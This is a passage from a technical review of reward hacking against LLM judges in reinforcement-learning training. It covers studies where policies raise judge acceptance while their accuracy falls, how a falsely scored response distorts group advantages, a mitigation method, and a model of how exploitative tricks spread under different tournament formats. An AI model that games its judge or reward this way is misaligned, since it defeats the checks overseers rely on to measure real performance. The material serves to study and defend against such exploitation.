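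Controlled studies of judge strength have mostly used pointwise judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics with 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judge received each solution but not the correct answer, and the reward reflected its confidence that the solution was right. The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance rates. The policy's average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12. In one case, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

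When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the training recipe could improve it. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with that reward, so its flat results can't be attributed to the judges.

Better judges limited how far the exploitation went. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, while the others accepted between 76% and 99%. It is less clear what determines how quickly exploitation begins. In two comparisons that Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger capability lead over its policy was exploited sooner, which contradicts the theory that a larger lead delays exploitation. But 12 combinations of judge and policy are too few to separate the effect of this lead from that of the judge's own accuracy.

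Beam's move to stronger judges fits these results, although its anchors changed at the same time. In Wang's experiments, judges of similar size but from different families also differed widely, so size is a poor guide to which judge will stay reliable.

### One corrupted score in a group

A response that deceives the judge also distorts the advantages of the other responses in its group, as D's inflated score did in the earlier example of bunched scores. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, analyze a group where one response gets an undeserved high score and the rest score zero. In a group of eight, the other seven each get an advantage of −0.38, however large the false score is. Reducing the advantage of the falsely scored response afterwards doesn't change theirs.

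Tian and colleagues' method scores each response twice, for example with two different judges, and treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability. It gives unreliable responses less weight when calculating the group's baseline, then shrinks the whole group's update if most responses are unreliable. In training on medical reasoning, an independent judge's score rose from 0.271 to 0.317, and the share of responses that overclaimed fell from 24.6% to 22.0%. These experiments used pointwise scores, so how much the method would add to a tournament is unknown.

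Ranks already limit some of this damage. Suppose H, the worst of the eight responses in the earlier examples, deceives the judge and wins all its round-robin matches. H's advantage rises from −1.53 to +1.53, and each of the others drops one place, losing about 0.44. D's advantage falls from +0.22 to −0.22, so training now discourages D. But A to G keep their order and spacing. If advantages were computed from scores instead of ranks, a very large false score for H would leave all seven at about −0.38.

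### Is any format harder to exploit?

No experiment has used the same judge to train policies under several tournament formats and measured how much each policy exploited that judge. Motwani and colleagues compared a round-robin only against scores. They suggest Swiss tournaments to reduce the number of comparisons, which can exceed 360 per group with 13 criteria, but did not try one. The second judge preferred the policies that Yang and colleagues trained with knockout tournaments. This hints that those policies depended less on the training judge's preferences, but the second judge assessed overall quality rather than exploitation.

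The Beam report offers a way to estimate the difference before training. Reflection's team models how a habit spreads from its share of responses, π, and its reward advantage, g. The advantage is the number of within-group standard deviations by which responses with the habit outscore the others. If L is the log-odds of the habit, log(π/(1 − π)), then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

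where κη is a constant for the training recipe, fitted on one completed run. The team measured π and g from a few dozen groups before training began, and could predict whether a bad habit would spread or fade under a given reward. The formula also implies that a rare trick starts slowly. At a share of 1%, its log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly than at 50%, so a short trial run could easily miss it.

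Suppose one response in eight uses a trick that wins every match. The value of g then follows from the advantages in each format:

| Reward | Response with the trick | Average of the other seven | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score far above the rest | +2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 |
| Knockout, by wins | +2.02 | −0.29 | 2.31 |
| Round-robin | +1.53 | −0.22 | 1.75 |
| Win or loss against an anchor that half the group beats | +1.00 | −0.14 | 1.14 |

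By this estimate, the trick would initially spread about a third faster with a knockout than with a round-robin, and slowest of the three with an anchor. But a response that won every match on merit would get the same advantage, so a format with a low g also slows genuine improvement. Real tricks also fail sometimes, and may work only in close matches, which Swiss pairing makes more common. A developer could add a known flaw, such as padding, to some responses in stored groups, have the judge compare every pair, and calculate g for each format from the same verdicts.
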